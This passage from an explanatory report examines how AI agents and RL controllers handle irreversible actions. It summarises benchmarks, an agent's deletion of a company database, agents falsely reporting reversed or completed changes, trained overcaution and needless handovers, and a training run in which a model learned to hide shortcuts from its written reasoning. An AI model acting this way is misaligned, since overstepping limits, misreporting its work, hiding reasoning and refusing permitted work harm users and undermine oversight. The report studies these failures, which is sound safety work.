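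| Recovery RL | Examples of violations | Every violation | Where recovery is still possible | The critic misses the danger |
| Shield | Everything the plant might do | The quantities in the rules | Where the shield can always win | The guarantee lapses |
| Control barrier | How fast each command changes the state | The current state, accurately | Within the safe set | The filter allows too much |
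| Simplex | What the trusted controller can recover from | How close the plant is to that boundary | Within the boundary | The switch comes too late |

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) guarantees zero violations of cost limits during learning only if the agent already knows a strictly safe policy. If the agent knows only that one exists, the guarantee weakens to a bound on the total violation. At the solvent tank, keeping every valve shut would usually be a safe policy.

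### Simulators and old records

An agent can learn in a simulator, where no error is permanent, provided that the simulator resembles the real plant. The match is never exact, so engineers often train the agent on many simulated versions with different friction, weights or delays, a practice called domain randomization. Here again, an average can hide a serious failure. Suppose an agent's policy spills nothing in nine simulated plants and 100 litres in the tenth. Its average spill is 10 litres, which meets an average limit of 20, but the real plant may be like the tenth.

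*SPiDR* (As, Qu et al., 2025) makes the agent avoid situations in which different simulators predict different outcomes. It runs each action in several simulated versions of the environment, measures the variance *v* of the predicted next states, and adds *λv* to the cost. The real cost provably stays within its limit if *λ* is large enough and the mismatch between the simulators and reality is bounded. On two real robots, the resulting policies met the safety limits without further training, which policies from ordinary domain randomization often fail to do. However, the agent may avoid actions that are safe in reality because their outcomes are uncertain in simulation.

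The method can't detect an error that all the simulators share. If none of them includes the sewer, they all predict the same result when the drain opens, so *v* is close to zero and the agent has no reason to avoid the drain.

Old records come from the real plant, but they may contain none of the accidents that Recovery RL needs to learn from. Engineers could use the records to correct the simulator and then simulate the accidents.

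### Real robots and a distillation column

Most of the best recent results on real hardware come from robots. Mestres and colleagues trained policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone in simulation, then ran them on the machines without further training. The humanoid carried out whole-body movements and the drone flew between waypoints without collisions. These results are good, but they don't demonstrate the guarantee in the team's proof because the software didn't meet all of its assumptions.

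Other teams let robots learn in the real world within fixed limits. In *ENPIRE* (2026), AI coding agents improve the policies of real robots on tasks such as inserting pins and zip ties. If a robot leaves its permitted range of positions and movements, the trial counts as a failure and an automatic reset follows. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses simple geometric rules to prevent collisions, and the robot replays part of a successful demonstration when it gets stuck. Learning on real robots is practical in these experiments because a failed insertion is easy to undo, so they are poor evidence about errors that are harder to undo, such as a solvent leak.

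A learned controller has run a distillation column for the Japanese chemical manufacturer JSR. The automation company Yokogawa developed its learning algorithm with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Automation World's *Artificial Intelligence Autonomously Controls JSR Chemical Plant* reports that the first test ran for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The controller had to keep the product within specification while the weather and the supply of waste heat from other processes varied. According to Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, Yokogawa begins such projects with a plant simulator, so the controller doesn't have to start by experimenting on the column.

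After a scheduled shutdown, Yokogawa revised the controller using data on its behavior, and the new version started work in April 2022. It operated two valves (Yokogawa, *"A world's first" is now routine*). Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials, formerly JSR's elastomers business, had formally adopted the system after almost a year of operation.

ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura told a Yokogawa conference in 2026 that the company didn't want to replace conventional controllers where they already worked well. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* quotes Sakura as saying that they looked instead for a process that still needed frequent action by operators and had useful data. The deployment is good evidence that a learned controller can do a narrow job on a real chemical plant for months. It is much weaker evidence about rare accidents,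 since the company can learn little about an event expected once in a hundred years from even a full year without one.

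## What do current AI agents do when an action cannot be undone?

A language-model agent forms most of its habits before anyone connects it to physical equipment. Researchers have measured these habits mainly in office software and coding. The tests most relevant to the solvent tank give an agent an ordinary, well-meant instruction and then check what else it changed.

### Acting before asking

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each of 11 models ran once on every task, and the agents made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs.

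For each task, the designers listed the changes the user had authorised, including which message, event or ticket the agent could change and which of its fields. A program extracts every successful change from the log of the agent's tool calls and, apart from a few bookkeeping entries, counts any change not on the list as unauthorised. If the user asks the agent to cancel one meeting in a weekly series, cancelling the whole series is a violation. Three human reviewers checked a sample of changes and reached a clear majority on 78 of them. The majority agreed with the program on 72 of those 78.

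The tasks contain four kinds of trap:

| Situation | Example | Runs with an unauthorised change |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | Two emails match the one the user wants forwarded | 38.8% |
| Tempting extra step | The agent answers a customer and also comments on a linked internal ticket | 11.0% |
| Look-alike target | The agent replies to an older or similar email | 7.8% |
| Effects on other people | Moving a meeting sends new invitations to outside partners | 6.5% |

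The agents had standing instructions to ask a question if a request was ambiguous, so on those tasks any change they made before asking counted as a violation. They acted without asking in 76.1% of the ambiguous runs where the target record was connected to others in a series or thread, but in only 10.6% of those where it stood alone. A chemical plant is more like the first case, since its tanks share pumps, pipes and drains.

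Among runs that met their goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change. Those runs include every run on an ambiguous task, because such a task has no goal to fail. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, the share was 4.1%.

Models with similar success rates differed widely in how often they made unauthorised changes. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 each met their goals in about 88% of runs, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%. In a smaller test with three models, a policy of asking for confirmation cut the rate of unauthorised changes by 52% to 71%, but also lowered the share of goals met by 13 to 17 percentage points.

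SABench measures whether a change was authorised, not whether anyone can undo it. It counts a stray comment on an internal ticket, which someone can delete, the same as an email to the wrong customer, which no one can take back. About half of the runs with violations had effects outside the workspace. This is the benchmark's closest measure of irreversibility, but it doesn't show whether the agents were any more careful with those changes.

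### Finished tasks and deleted files

An agent can also complete its task by doing permanent damage, which Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) call harmful success in *VERIHARM-BENCH*. In their example, a user wants the contents of one file added to another, using a script that can run several times without adding the same lines twice. The agent meets this requirement by emptying the first file after copying it. The combined file is correct, so a test that checks only the requested result will pass.

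Four coding agents attempted 150 such tasks, each with one hidden test for the requested result and another for a particular harm. On average, the agents completed 95.1% of the tasks but only 37.0% without causing the harm. GPT-5.6-Sol did best on this second measure, at 44.7%, and Claude Opus 4.8 did worst, at 26.7%.

Chen and colleagues selected these tasks for producing harm, so the numbers don't estimate how often coding agents do damage in ordinary use. They had an AI model slightly reword an ordinary task, leaving out a detail or giving the agent more discretion. The model kept revising, for up to five attempts, until an agent both completed the task and caused the harm. AI judges then picked the best 150 of the 1,046 successful candidates. Human reviewers checked 25 of these and accepted 84% as fair tests.

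Harmful wordings were easy to find. When GPT-5.5 reworded the tasks, it found a harmful version of about 70% of them, averaged over the four agents used in the search. The same wordings also produced harmful actions when Chen and colleagues later tested four stronger agents.

About half of the harms involved deleting or emptying data, which is irreversible if no copy exists. Nearly a quarter involved loosening file permissions, which an administrator can tighten again. The overall score combines both kinds of harm.

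User reports show that agents cause permanent losses outside laboratories. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, searched 16,586 GitHub issues about 13 coding models and tools. They confirmed 547 safety failures, 134 of which involved destructive operations such as deleting data or code without permission. They gave 150 failures their top severity grade, reserved for immediate, irreversible harm. In one of these, a user reported that an agent had deleted 3,421 lines of working code in an eight-hour session. In another, an agent ran up $2,400 in unnecessary cloud charges, so they count lost money as irreversible harm as well as lost work.

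These counts can't provide a failure rate because people don't file issues about successful runs. More than 65% of the failures happened during bug fixing or setup, but that may be because developers use agents more often for that work.

The study also found 86 incidents in which an agent claimed, without evidence, to have done something. In one, the user had forbidden any change to existing code, but the agent changed a configuration file and then falsely reported that it had reversed the change. Similarly, Joo and Kim's agent reported setpoint changes at a working plant that it had never made. If an agent falsely reports that it has shut the sewer gate, the operators may not check the gate until the solvent has gone through it.

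### A rule the agent could recite

In 221 of the 547 GitHub incidents, the agent broke an explicit instruction. The best-documented similar case involving a destructive command happened at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's main database on 24 April 2026 with a single call to Railway, the company's cloud provider.

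*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) gives the account of the company's founder, Jeremy Crane. The agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found that its credentials didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which took about nine seconds and required no confirmation. The volume held the live data, and the backups disappeared from view with it.

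*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account by Abdelwahab, confirms that the agent gave the command. The agent was able to do so because it had found an access token on the user's machine, and the token gave it full access to the account.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent quoted one of its rules. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026) reproduces the rule, which forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requested them. The agent had deleted the volume through Railway's interface, and the rule literally covers only Git, but the agent didn't use that as an excuse. Gizmodo's *Claude-powered agent apparently deletes company database, debases itself further in confession* quotes it as calling the deletion "far worse than a force push", a Git command that the rule names as an example.

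So once someone had told the model that something had gone wrong, it could recognise the deletion as irreversible and extend the rule to it. That doesn't show it had considered the rule beforehand, and an explanation written afterwards is weak evidence of what caused the action. If the explanation is right, the agent also made a factual mistake, because it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy. A rule against irreversible actions doesn't help an agent that is wrong about which data, or which tank, its command will affect.

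An agent can also lose an instruction before needing it. ICAEW describes how Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it deleted emails from her inbox anyway. Yue had tested it on a small dummy inbox. She later explained that her real inbox was so large that the agent had lost the instruction.

The PocketOS data was recoverable because Railway kept separate off-site backups for disasters. Leib reports that Railway restored the database within 30 minutes of speaking to Crane. The deletion was therefore irreversible for the agent and for PocketOS, but not for Railway. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard already had 48 hours to undo it, but the interface the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to that interface, so users have time to recover a volume even if their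 agent deletes it carelessly.

### Robots in simulated homes

Tests of models that control robots mostly measure whether the model recognises or refuses something dangerous. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test recognition by giving the model a description or picture of a scene, in some cases based on hospital injury reports, and having it judge whether an action would be acceptable. The questions cover danger in general rather than irreversibility. A correct answer also doesn't show what the model would do with a robot arm, since the PocketOS agent gave the right answer when asked but didn't act on it.

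*AGENTSAFE* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) tested five vision-language models in a household simulator. The models received 1,350 hazardous orders in 45 simulated rooms, divided equally between harming a person, damaging the home and damaging the robot. The software translated each model's plan into movements the simulated robot could carry out.

All five models were much more willing to damage property than to hurt people. They refused 32% to 90% of orders to harm a person, but only 2% to 28% of orders to damage the home, such as setting fire to the curtains. The robot completed at most 22% of the orders to damage the home, but this is poor evidence of caution. Some plans failed because the simulator didn't support the necessary action, and one model completed fewer than 5% of harmless orders too.

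AGENTSAFE doesn't isolate irreversibility either. Its orders to harm people include poisoning a drink and trapping someone in a bathroom, and only the second can be easily reversed, by opening the door. The orders are also openly harmful, while the tank agent's instruction to empty the tank by noon is reasonable. The models tested, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are several generations older than those in the software tests.

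The table compares these tests with two experiments from earlier sections, Shaik and Venkataraman's REVERSAL-BENCH and Joo and Kim's trial in a drying plant.

| Test | What the model receives | What it tests | Does it isolate irreversibility? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABench | Ordinary office requests | Action in simulated software | No |
| VeriHarm-Bench | Ordinary requests, reworded until an agent did harm | Action on files in a sealed-off computer | No |
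| ASIMOV | Questions about dangerous scenes | Recognition in text and images | No |
| AGENTSAFE | Hazardous orders | Choice in a household simulator | No |
| REVERSAL-BENCH | Images of a simulated robot | Recognition of whether it can still recover | Yes |
| Drying-plant trial | Ordinary control tasks | Action on hardware | No, since the changes were easy to reverse |

None of them combines an ordinary instruction, real equipment and a command that nobody can undo.

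### From files to valves

Some of the software results probably carry over to physical equipment, because an agent changes a setpoint with the same kind of tool call it uses to move a meeting. If a plant has two solvent tanks and a manager asks the agent to empty "the solvent tank", the agent faces the same problem as when two emails match a request. SABench gives good reason to expect that some models will pick a tank without asking.

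Agents' error rates are also high for a task like draining the tank. By the earlier calculation, a test that costs 1 is worth running before an irreversible drain whenever the chance of error is above 1%. On SABench's unambiguous tasks, agents made unauthorised changes in 8.4% of runs. If one in eight of those changes were as serious as draining good solvent, the chance of such an error would be just above 1%. The comparison is rough because the tasks are very different, but it supports checking before every irreversible drain command until someone has measured an agent's errors at the plant itself.

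The software results are much weaker evidence of how bad the consequences would be. Railway could restore the PocketOS database from a copy, but the works can't restore drained solvent that way. Many software losses look permanent until someone finds a backup, so the GitHub reports may overstate how many were permanent. Opening a drain valve is more likely to be mistaken for a reversible action, because closing the valve looks like an undo.

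Time also matters more in a plant, which keeps running while the agent decides what to do, whereas the records in SABench change only when the agent changes them. VeriHarm-Bench checks files only at the end of a run, so it misses a permission that the agent loosens and later restores, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The same method would miss a drain valve that the agent opened for two minutes and then shut, unless the test also measured the solvent.

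These tests also don't show whether a model becomes more careful when it knows that a command is irreversible. It may be more careful with a drain valve than with a calendar, or less careful because it has seen fewer examples of what can go wrong. An experimenter could test this by giving an agent the same draining task twice, once with the gate at the site boundary shut and once with it open. If the agent checks the batch more often when the gate is open and the draining can't be undone, it is responding to the irreversibility and not just to the word "solvent".

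## Can caution about irreversible actions be trained into a model?

An agent that checks the batch more often when the sewer gate is open needs several skills. A developer could try to train each of them, and a model can learn one without the others. The agent has to know what an action does, for example that the drain leads to the sewer. It has to prefer a recoverable route, such as pumping the solvent to the holding tank, even though this takes 30 minutes longer. It also has to stop and ask when it can't settle a question itself.

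### Knowing about a hazard and planning around it

In *CAPSafe*, Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between recognising a danger and avoiding it. They gave nine language models written descriptions of a home and asked whether a single action would be safe there. Qwen3-32B, an open model, was right 92.6% of the time. The models then planned 243 whole tasks, such as boiling a potato, in homes with an average of 12 potential hazards. A simulator carried out each plan and checked every step. Qwen3-32B's plans were both safe and successful in only 15.6% of tasks.

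Some prompts included two worked examples of plans that avoided hazards, and others included general safety guidelines. For the four proprietary models, either addition raised the average share of safe and successful plans from 26% to 47%. For the five open models, the examples raised it from 13% to 25%, but the guidelines raised it only to 14%. The examples helped every model at least slightly.

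The experiment gave this help in the prompt, so it doesn't show what a model would retain from training. The proprietary models were also better planners, and their planning ability probably matters more than who owns them. Still, the result is a reason to train small models on complete safe plans as well as rules. CAPSafe grades hazards by severity rather than reversibility, and many of its hazards, such as a dirty plate, are easy to fix.

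### A habit tied to the names of tools

The experiments in *Small agents should know what their tools do* deal with irreversibility more directly. The researchers built a simulated office with 18 tools for email, calendars, contacts and task lists. Each tool is labeled according to whether it computes something, reads data, makes a change that someone can correct later, or makes a change that nobody can undo. The last group, which the researchers call destructive, includes deleting data, contacting other people and spending money.

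These labels let a program check an agent's behaviour without a human or AI judge. The agent must get the user's confirmation before every destructive call, read data before changing it, and never repeat an action that would take effect again, such as sending an email.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 5,976 correct runs in this office and about 15,000 examples from public datasets of tool use. They also told every model, trained or not, to confirm before any irreversible action. On new tasks of the kinds it was trained on, the model's success rate rose from 53% to 99%. Before training, the model made 94 destructive calls without confirmation in 498 tasks, and training eliminated nearly all of them.

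The researchers then tested the models in an online shop, with 17 tools that had not appeared in training. The confirmation rule was the same, and the destructive actions were buying, cancelling and refunding.

| Training | Shop tasks completed | Destructive calls without confirmation, in 547 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 7 |
| Office runs and public data | 79.0% | 37 |
| The same, with stock refusals filtered out of the public data | 82.6% | 24 |
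| Filtered data, with some tasks whose tool is missing | 77.9% | 42 |
| Filtered data, with effect labels shown and some tools renamed | 83.9% | 19 |
| Filtered data, with some requests that the available tools can't serve | 73.9% | 64 |
| Filtered data, then 300 more steps of the same training | 83.7% | 24 |
| Filtered data, then suppression of bad actions (unlikelihood training) | 62.9% | 16 |
| Filtered data, then suppression of bad actions (negative preference optimisation) | 71.3% | 16 |
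| Filtered data, then training to prefer good actions to bad ones (direct preference optimisation) | 67.1% | 5 |

Most of the trained models completed more shop tasks than the original, but all but one were more likely to spend or refund money without asking. The original model seems to have applied the written rule to whatever tools it had. Training replaced this with a habit of confirming before particular office actions, and the habit didn't carry over to "place order". One trained model made a correct, confirmed purchase, then placed the same order twice more because the user was unhappy with how it had worded its answer. The same mistake at the works could add a chemical to a tank three times.

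The researchers tried to break the link with names by showing the model the effect labels and renaming the tools in a third of the office runs. Unconfirmed calls fell from 24 to 19, a drop too small to rule out chance. Teaching the model when to decline, using examples of requests that the available tools couldn't serve, made it better at declining such requests but raised its unconfirmed calls to 64. It had apparently learned to choose between declining and acting, without the option of asking first.

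Direct preference optimisation trained a model against bad actions, using 7,580 pairs that each showed a good and a bad next step from the same point in a conversation. The resulting model was the only trained one that made fewer unconfirmed calls than the original, but it completed 16.6 percentage points fewer shop tasks than the model that had only continued its earlier training.

Three other small models showed the same pattern. Their unconfirmed calls in the shop rose from 1, 2 and 2 before training to 45, 6 and 39 afterwards. This comparison is weaker, because the untrained versions completed only 8% to 14% of the tasks and may rarely have reached a purchase.

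None of the Qwen3-4B models, including the original, learned to ask which of two contacts with the same first name the user meant. They failed every such task, and one model invited the wrong person to a meeting in 22 of 45 cases. The training runs included requests where the model had to ask for a missing detail, such as the time of a meeting, but this evidently didn't teach it to ask about a detail with two possible meanings. A model working at a plant with two solvent tanks would therefore need training examples in which the right response to "empty the solvent tank" is to ask which one.

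All these models have at most 4 billion parameters and the tasks need about two calls on average, so larger models may generalise better. Larger models would still be limited by the labels, which are fixed for each tool even when reversibility depends on the situation. For example, pumping solvent into the holding tank is reversible only while that tank is empty.

### When to recover and when to call for help

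Asking isn't always the right response to danger. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for robots, contains 1,092 single images and 540 sequences of images that show a task in progress. For a single image, the model can go ahead, refuse, ask a question, or go ahead with precautions. For a sequence, it can also recover from a failure by itself or hand over to a person.

Recovery is correct only if the failure has caused no irreversible harm and the robot has a workable remedy. If a glass beaker is leaning against the edge of its holder, the robot should regrip and reposition it. If a steriliser door is still locked after three attempts to open it, the robot should stop and call a technician. To get full credit, a model must choose the right response, identify the risk and propose a workable next step.

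Cui and colleagues trained two small models on 40,016 examples. The table shows the results for the larger one, Qwen3.5-4B.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct, single images | 37.3% | 52.2% |
| Fully correct, sequences | 13.1% | 27.4% |
| Went ahead when it should not have, single images | 64.7% | 7.0% |
| Restricted a harmless task, single images | 1.9% | 17.4% |
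| Restricted a harmless task, sequences | 47.4% | 71.9% |
| Tried to recover when a person was needed | 52.8% | 0% |
| Handed over a failure it could have fixed | 7.1% | 55.6% |

Training nearly eliminated the dangerous errors but led to many more needless handovers to an operator. The share of recoverable failures that the model handled fully correctly fell from 17.2% to 2.0%. Needless handovers can be dangerous too. If solvent is running towards the sewer and the agent calls an operator to shut a gate that it could have shut itself, the delay may use up the six-minute recovery window.

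The mix of training examples may explain part of this. "Go ahead" was the right answer in only 220 of the 10,073 training sequences (about 2%). It was the right answer for 27% of the single images, where the model restricted far fewer harmless tasks. Cui and colleagues didn't train a model on a more balanced mix, so this explanation is only a plausible guess. The mix also can't explain the needless handovers, because the training sequences contained more recoveries (18%) than handovers (15%).

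Much larger models are overcautious as well. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best scores of the models that Cui and colleagues compared, but it restricted 42% of harmless sequences and 49% of harmless images. Ambiguous tasks probably don't explain this, because experts who relabelled a sample of the harmless cases accepted a second response for only 4% to 5% of them. All the images came from a video generator and the models answered in writing, so the results don't show how the models would act with real equipment.

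### What developers write down

Developers also train caution through general written principles. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks its Claude models to be helpful "while avoiding actions that are unsafe, unethical, or deceptive". According to Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, Anthropic uses the document in training to produce synthetic examples and to rank the model's responses. The constitution relies mainly on principles, with a few fixed prohibitions such as a ban on helping to make biological weapons. Mor, Abend and colleagues point out in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the document is written for Claude itself and explains the reasons behind its values.

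OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), OpenAI made faithfulness to human intent the foundation of the spec and treated instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people want. It argued that more capable models need judgement when instructions don't cover a situation, and said it was exploring ways to train models to understand why the principles matter.

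The manager's order to have the solvent tank empty by noon didn't mention the sewer, so it doesn't settle whether the agent may drain the solvent there. An agent that follows the manager's intent would pump the solvent to the holding tank. But, as in the PocketOS case, a principle can help only if the agent knows, or finds out, what its command will affect.

CAPSafe gives some reason to expect general principles to work better in large models than in small ones. This evidence is indirect because CAPSafe's guidelines were in the prompt, while Anthropic trains its models on its constitution. A direct test would compare two copies of a model, one trained on the constitution and one not, by giving both the same drain command with the gate open and with it shut.

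### Putting the judgement in a separate guard

Another option is to leave the agent as it is and train a second model to judge its actions. *EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that receives an image of the scene and the agent's proposed action, decides whether the action is risky, and names the hazard. The smaller of its two versions takes about half a second per check.

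The training set contains 15,100 pairs of images and actions, many of which differ in only one respect. For example, watering a plant above a power strip is risky, but moving the power strip is harmless, even though the hazard is still in the picture, and so is watering the plant once the strip is gone. Other scenes contain several hazards, and the guard must identify which one the action would trigger. A guard that reacts to every power strip, or to every mention of watering, will therefore get many examples wrong.

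Without this kind of training, models tend to raise too many alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model, classified 83.3% of the harmless cases as risky. Models also detected obvious dangers such as fire more readily than contamination and chemical exposure, which matter most at the solvent tank.

Training made the guard more accurate, but not enough to make it reliable. On generated images like those in its training set, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 58.3% to 71.2%. On 329 real photographs, it rose only from 47.3% to 54.3%, little better than chance. On a sample of those photographs, people averaged 85.6% and the guard 50.5%. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the guard can't assess hazards outside the camera's view, which at the works would include everything in the sewer pipe.

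*RoboSafe* (2025) describes a guard that needs no training of its own. The guard uses Gemini 2.5 Flash, eight worked examples and a growing memory of earlier cases to write short conditions in code, which it checks before each action. These conditions can cover the scene, such as whether there is a fork in the microwave, or the order of events, such as whether the agent turned off the stove within two steps of turning it on.

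Given dangerous household instructions in a simulator, agents without a guard carried out 84.1% of the hazardous plans on average, while agents with the RoboSafe guard carried out 4.8%. RoboSafe reduced success on harmless tasks only from 96% to 89%. ThinkSafe, an earlier guard, let through 7.6% of the hazardous plans but cut success on harmless tasks to 24%. On longer tasks where the order of steps mattered, RoboSafe raised the share that agents finished safely from 8% to 32%, so agents still failed most of these tasks.

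Most of the dangerous instructions were obvious, such as pouring water on a laptop, so they were easier to catch than a reasonable instruction to empty a tank. RoboSafe's conditions about the order of actions are closer to what the works needs, because a rule could require the agent to shut the gate soon after solvent enters the pipe. However, RoboSafe measures that delay in steps, and the works would need a limit in minutes.

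A separate guard can be changed without changing the agent's own behavior, which is a clear advantage over retraining the agent. The office training made a model more careful with familiar tools but less careful with new ones. The guard may still make the same errors as the agent if both come from the same model.

### How training can teach the wrong lesson

The wrong lesson a model learns most easily is to refuse. About 780 of the public examples in the small-agent study contained stock phrases such as "I don't have access to tools". After training on them, Qwen3-4B answered 374 of 400 simple requests in a standard test without calling a tool, whereas the original model had called one every time. In 255 of those 374, it denied having access to the tool it had just been given. It still succeeded on 99% of office tasks like those in its training, so the researchers found the problem only because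 they also ran an outside test.

Filtering out those phrases nearly restored the model's accuracy, but it also removed examples of justified refusals. Before any training, the model correctly declined 89% of requests that none of its tools could serve, but after training on the filtered data, it declined only 75%. A plant that trained an agent on records full of "please contact your supervisor" could run into both problems.

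A model can also learn to base its caution on the wording of an instruction instead of the physical facts. Without the image, the 4-billion-parameter model trained by Cui and colleagues still got 33.7% of the single-image cases fully right. Without the instruction, it got 3.2%. Some reliance on wording is legitimate, since an order to hurt someone is wrong whatever the image shows. Training also raised the score without images by only 6 points, compared with 15 points for the full task, so most of the improvement depended on seeing the scene. But a model that decides from the text alone will treat "drain the tank" the same way whether the gate is open or shut.

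Rewarding a model for asking for confirmation can also fail to prevent wrong actions. The simulated user in the office agreed to every proposal it recognised, including proposals to change the wrong item. If a model proposed deleting the wrong meeting and the user agreed, deleting it would fail the task but not count as a safety violation. One trained model deleted the wrong one of two meetings with the same title in 12 of 29 cases. Training should reward a confirmation question only if it identifies the right item, such as the right tank.

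Penalties can teach a model to hide what it does. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which the company accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working on a problem. The penalty mostly taught the model not to write about shortcuts. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

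The works could make the same mistake by penalising any reasoning that considers opening the drain. The agent might then open it without writing anything first, and the operators would lose a useful warning. A penalty for draining good solvent should depend on what reaches the sewer in a simulation, whatever the agent wrote.

### A training set for the tank

The works could adapt the paired cases in EMBGuard so that the agent can't succeed by reacting to a single word or following a blanket rule. In each row of the table below, the instruction and the main facts stay the same, and one detail changes the right response. In cases where the agent proposes to drain the tank, the holding tank is out of service and there is a 5% chance that an untested batch is good solvent.

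| What stays the same | One version, with the right response | The other version, with the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Draining an untested batch | Gate shut, and a pump can return the solvent cheaply: drain it | Gate open: test the batch first |
| Draining with the gate open | Laboratory has confirmed the batch is waste: drain it | No test yet: test the batch first |
| Pumping to a working holding tank | Holding tank empty: pump | Holding tank contains another solvent: ask an operator |
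| Setting the tank level to zero | Controller uses the pump, and the holding tank is ready: write the setpoint | Controller uses the drain, and the gate is open: test the batch first |
| "Empty the solvent tank" | The site has one solvent tank: start work | The site has two: ask which one |
| Solvent already running towards the gate | Gate works: shut it, then report | Gate jammed: call an operator at once |

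The instruction should leave out the detail that determines whether an action is reversible, so that the agent has to read the gate's position or look up how the controller empties the tank. Training can teach the agent to make these checks, which it needs because it can't be taught the layout of every plant. A simulator that includes the sewer could label each action by trying to undo it, much as Shaik and Venkataraman did for a robot arm.

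The wording of the training examples should also vary. The same drain valve should be called "drain" in some examples, "outlet 4" in others and "transfer line" in a few. Words such as "danger" and "permanent" should also appear in harmless cases. The small-agent study renamed tools in only a third of its office runs, with little effect, so it would be sensible to rename them in every run.

About half of the examples should end with the agent simply doing the job, because a shortage of such cases may have contributed to the overcaution in EmbodiSafety. A pair should count as correct only if the agent gets both versions right, so that an agent that always drains or always asks scores zero on the table.

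The final test should use equipment that never appeared in training, such as a furnace or a centrifuge. The office agents were tested this way in the shop, where a model with an almost perfect record on familiar tools had become less likely to ask before spending money.

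## What does functional safety require of equipment that can do permanent harm?

Even a model that passed a test on an unfamiliar furnace or centrifuge would sometimes send a bad command, so the people running the plant have to plan for the damage it could do. Engineers have long had the same problem with human operators and ordinary controllers. They handle it through functional safety, which means adding equipment that brings a plant to a safe state when the normal controls go wrong.

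The basic standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote for electrical, electronic and programmable safety equipment in any industry. The current edition dates from 2010. IEC 61511 adapts IEC 61508 to process plants such as refineries and chemical works. Both assume that the normal controller will sometimes be wrong, so a plant owner can apply them to an AI agent without knowing how it reaches its decisions.

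### From a hazard to a set of layers

Engineers begin by listing the hazards of a plant and estimating how often each would cause harm if nothing stopped it. The owner sets a tolerable frequency for each kind of harm. If the estimate exceeds the tolerable frequency, independent layers of protection have to reduce it to that level, and the engineers assign each layer a share of the reduction. They then specify, build and test each layer, keep testing it for as long as the plant runs, and repeat the analysis whenever someone changes the plant.

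ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) repeats IEC 61508's definitions of harm and risk. Harm is injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Neither definition mentions reversibility, but it affects risk limits through the tolerable frequency of an event. If the solvent tank would overflow into a walled basin, and a crew could pump the solvent back the same day, the works might accept an overflow once in 100 years. If the vapour could catch fire and kill someone, the works might accept an overflow only once in 50,000 years, a limit 500 times stricter for the same mistake by the agent.

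IEC 61508 also ranks ways to reduce risk, preferring an inherently safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. At the works, the safest design would have no pipe from the tank to the sewer, so that no command could send solvent there. An automatic gate in the pipe would be a protective device. An instruction telling the agent not to drain good solvent is closest to information for users, the weakest measure. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had an instruction of that kind.

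### Random failures and design faults

A random hardware failure comes from wear or chance, as when a valve sticks. Nobody can predict when a particular valve will stick, but records from thousands of valves show how often it happens. Adding a backup valve or testing more often reduces the risk.

A systematic failure follows from a definite cause, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something similar can remove it. If an engineer sets the tank's high-level trip above the rim, the trip will fail every time, and so will a second trip with the same setting. Software doesn't wear out, so its faults are all systematic. IEC 61508 therefore grades software by how rigorously engineers specified, wrote and checked it, instead of assigning it a failure rate. The grade is called systematic capability.

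A language model doesn't fit this scheme well. Its errors can look random because, as CISA notes, developers usually build some randomness into its output, so the same request might produce a good command one day and a bad one the next. But the errors come from the model's training or instructions, so replacing a part won't fix them, and every copy of the model has the same fault.

Engineers normally find systematic faults by checking software against its specification. The ISO/IEC report notes that AI development depends less on a specification and more on data. It also warns that a model that keeps learning from common cases may neglect rare but critical ones, and that its behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested. At the works, an overfull tank would be one of those rare cases.

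### Safety integrity levels

A safety function is one job of the safety system, such as closing the supply valve when the tank gets too full. IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for how reliably a function must work. If the plant needs the function no more than once a year, the measure is the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the function fails when needed. If the plant needs it more often or continuously, the measure is the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

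| SIL | PFD, needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, needed more often |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
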